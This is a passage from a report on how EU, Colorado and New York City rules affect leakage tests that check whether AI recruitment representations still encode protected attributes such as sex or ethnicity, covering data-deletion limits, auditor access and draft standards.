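A recruitment system can go on sale without any outsider checking this evidence. Among the systems listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment and education, only biometric ones currently involve an outside assessment body. Article 77 allows public bodies that enforce fundamental rights to obtain a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, if they need it for their work. The documentation will include a leakage test only if the provider ran one.

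The high-risk duties apply from two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the systems listed in Annex III, including recruitment;
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which could include the hospital's X-ray detector if it is a medical device.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A platform that launches in 2027 and does not change its encoder might therefore never have to meet these duties for private employers. The amended Act does not specify whether replacing a removal step counts as a significant change.

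### Permission to use sensitive data

A leakage test needs a record of each person's Z, and EU law restricts who may keep such records for some attributes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. Van Bekkum lists six characteristics that EU anti-discrimination directives protect. Disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation are also special categories, but sex and age are not. The platform can therefore test for sex under the ordinary data protection rules, but it needs an exception to test for ethnicity.

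Explicit consent is one exception, but van Bekkum notes that organizations often cannot obtain valid consent. Article 4a of the AI Act offers another. It has been in force since 27 July 2026 and replaces Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk systems. Its second paragraph extends the permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models, without obliging them to look for bias. Van Bekkum gives the example of a Dutch dating app. National authorities had required its developer to correct bias in the algorithm, but the old exception did not apply because dating apps are not high-risk.

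Article 4a already applies, so providers can start work before the high-risk duties begin. They must meet six conditions:

| Condition | Consequence for a leakage test |
|---|---|
| Other data, such as synthetic or anonymized data, would not be effective | The provider must explain why testing on invented résumés is not enough |
| Technical limits on reuse, strong security and pseudonymization | Codes can replace names, but each list must stay linked to its label |
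| Strict and documented control of access | The provider has a record of who used the labels |
| No transfer to other parties and no access by them | An outside auditor may be unable to use the labels |
| Deletion once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Nobody can repeat the test on the same people |
| A written explanation of why the processing was strictly necessary | A later auditor can read the reasons but cannot see the data |

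The first condition should not be hard to meet, since synthetic résumés may leak differently from real ones. Strict necessity could still limit a test's size. Van Bekkum explains that EU courts take it to mean the least intrusive suitable measure, which favors small samples. But small samples can miss leakage, as they did in the independence tests by Simai and colleagues. A provider that wants a larger sample should calculate in advance how much leakage a smaller one could miss, and record the calculation.

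It is also unclear whether Article 4a covers tests on representations. Van Bekkum argued that the old exception allowed providers to look for bias in their datasets but not for bias encoded in the model. The first paragraph of Article 4a still refers to the dataset rules in Article 10(2)(f) and (g), so the argument still applies. On this reading, a provider could test résumés for proxies but perhaps not the representations its encoder computes from them. The second paragraph has no such reference, so a deployer might have wider permission than the provider of the same system, which lawmakers are unlikely to have intended.

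The platform can reasonably answer van Bekkum's argument by saying that its lists are a dataset, because its customers train classifiers on them. This answer is weaker for a hospital whose representations never leave its model.

### When correcting the bias ends the audit

Suppose the platform applies LEACE to remove ethnicity from its lists. A linear probe scores close to chance on new applicants, so the platform concludes that it has corrected the bias and deletes the ethnicity labels, as Article 4a requires. A year later, an auditor suspects that a neural network could still recover ethnicity. The lists may still exist, but without the labels nobody can train or score the network to check. A longer retention period would not have helped, because Article 4a requires deletion when the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

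The provider can keep its test results and its records of the deletion. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) is a compliance checklist that covers whether the provider has set a retention period, written a deletion procedure and logged each deletion in a way that others can verify. An auditor could use such logs to confirm that the labels were deleted, but not that the removal step worked.

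Keeping the labels for later use is risky. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) considers a company that collects sensitive data to correct bias in recruitment and then also uses the data for other purposes. It concludes that the company would breach both the AI Act and the GDPR, and probably the duty to delete. Using the labels to test the same removal step again is easier to defend because the purpose has not changed, but the platform would still have to explain why it had not deleted them after the first test.

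The ban on sharing creates a separate problem for outside audits. Slides on the website of the French data protection authority (CNIL, 2023) summarized the European Parliament's version as a ban on transmitting the data to a third party. The final text also bars other parties from accessing the data. It may therefore be unlawful for an outside auditor to see the labels even in a secure room at the platform's offices, an arrangement that would solve most trade-secret problems.

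Several readings or arrangements would ease the conflict:

1. "Other parties" could have the same meaning as "third parties" in the GDPR, which excludes contractors who process data on a company's behalf. The platform could then hire an auditor to work with the labels. But the auditor would be following the instructions of the company it was auditing, and independent researchers would still have no access.
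2. The platform could run the auditor's probes itself and return only the scores, as the previous section suggested for trade secrets. No label would then leave the platform.
3. "Corrected" could mean that the provider has confirmed the correction with several kinds of probe and again after each update. The provider could then keep the labels for a planned series of tests, and the retention period would stop it from keeping them indefinitely.
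4. The platform could collect new labels for each audit and delete them afterwards. This fits the text best, although each round would need its own justification.
5. The auditor could recruit volunteers who give explicit consent, submit their résumés and receive their lists. The platform would never hold the volunteers' ethnicity, and the auditor would not need Article 4a. The volunteers might differ from ordinary applicants, however.

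Under the fourth arrangement, the result may change because the new sample contains different people. Suppose the first audit found an AUROC of 0.53 and the second finds 0.60 with a new type of probe. To find out why, the auditor can also train the original type of probe on the new sample. If it scores 0.53 again, the first audit probably missed a leak. If it also scores 0.60, the applicants or the encoder have probably changed. This comparison requires the platform to keep the original probes' code and settings, which contain no personal data.

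### What data protection bodies and scholars say

*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) comments on the draft of Article 4a. It comes from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. The two bodies supported extending the exception, on the grounds that undetected bias may be a wider risk to people than using sensitive data to find it. For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted to allow this use only where bias could have sufficiently serious effects. They also stressed that data protection authorities would be the main supervisors of this processing.

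The Commission's draft required only that the processing be "necessary", and both bodies asked for "strictly necessary". *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the Council and the Parliament restored the stricter wording. The joint opinion's comments on Article 4a do not cover deletion, access for auditors or repeat tests.

Joint guidelines from the Commission and the Board might resolve some of these questions. Roccia (2026), in *A view from Brussels*, reported in mid-2026 that they would cover bias detection and that a final version could follow by the end of the year. Roccia also quotes Stephan Geering, a company privacy officer, who said of the new rules that "the balance isn't quite right yet". The GDPR may also change through a separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, which was still going through the legislative process in late October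 2026 (Fazlioglu, 2026, *EU AI Act*).

Scholars have examined the scope and purpose of the exception more closely than its effect on audits. Under Van Bekkum's reading, some leakage tests could not start, a more basic problem than being unable to repeat them. Until regulators clarify the exception, a platform that wants to test for ethnicity should write down, before it collects any labels, how it interprets the exception, which tests it plans to run and when it will consider the bias corrected.

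### European and international standards

The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally accepted for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, quote the Commission's 2023 request to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. In it, the Commission asked for procedures to detect and address biases and the "potential for proxy discrimination" in data. Of these texts, the request comes closest to calling for a leakage test.

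The planned standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists it under the date November 2026. The public abstract says the standard will provide concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, but does not set out the requirements. It covers both bias in data and bias from an algorithm's design, so it is broader than van Bekkum's reading of Article 10 and could include what an encoder does to its inputs. The abstract also refers to bias that is unwanted according to the provider's and deployer's own specification of the system. If the standard relies on such specifications, a leakage requirement may depend on whether the platform has declared leakage unwanted.

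A related document, ISO/IEC TS 12791, deals with unwanted bias in models that predict categories (classification) or quantities (regression). CEN and CENELEC adopted it in 2024. Davis and Schmidt stress that it is a technical specification and not a standard, so following it does not create a presumption of compliance. They add that it does not address the disputed questions of what bias is and how developers should reduce it.

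They also warn that European standards may end up too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems. Both risks apply to leakage tests. A standard that required only "appropriate testing" would let a developer report a bias score. If it named one probe and one threshold, developers could tune their removal steps to pass. If that probe were logistic regression, lists would pass even when a neural network could recover the attribute from them. A safer standard would prescribe the procedure, including tests on new people, several kinds of probe and a positive control, but leave the choice of probes open to revision.

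### Colorado and New York City

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024, but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with mandatory risk management programs and annual impact assessments (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, 2026). According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, companies also no longer have to report to the attorney general (*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026).

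The new law relies mainly on disclosure, whereas the old duty of care could have given a developer a reason to test whether removal worked. A developer that markets a system for important decisions, such as hiring, must tell its customers about the intended uses, the categories of training data, and known limitations and risks. It must also keep records for at least three years. People who receive an unfavorable decision can correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human review.

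Requiring disclosure of "known" limitations could discourage testing, because a platform that finds that its treated lists reveal sex has to disclose it, while one that never runs a leakage test may have nothing to report. The liability rules reduce the incentive to avoid testing. Developers and customers can both be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law, in proportion to their responsibility, and a contract cannot protect a company from the cost of its own discriminatory acts. But a discrimination case would concern a decision, so evidence of leakage would matter mainly as part of the explanation for that decision.

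Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) explains that claimants increasingly need to show that a feasible, less discriminatory alternative exists. A removal step could be such an alternative if it narrowed the difference in selection rates and kept predictions useful. To show this, the claimant would have to compare decisions made with and without the step. A lower AUROC for predicting sex from the representation would not be enough.

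New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools. The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. In the toy platform from the first section, the employer who looked only at the first number would get the best possible result, a ratio of 1 between the two selection rates. The audit does not cover the lists, so it would not reveal that the same employer could switch to a rule that invites no men.
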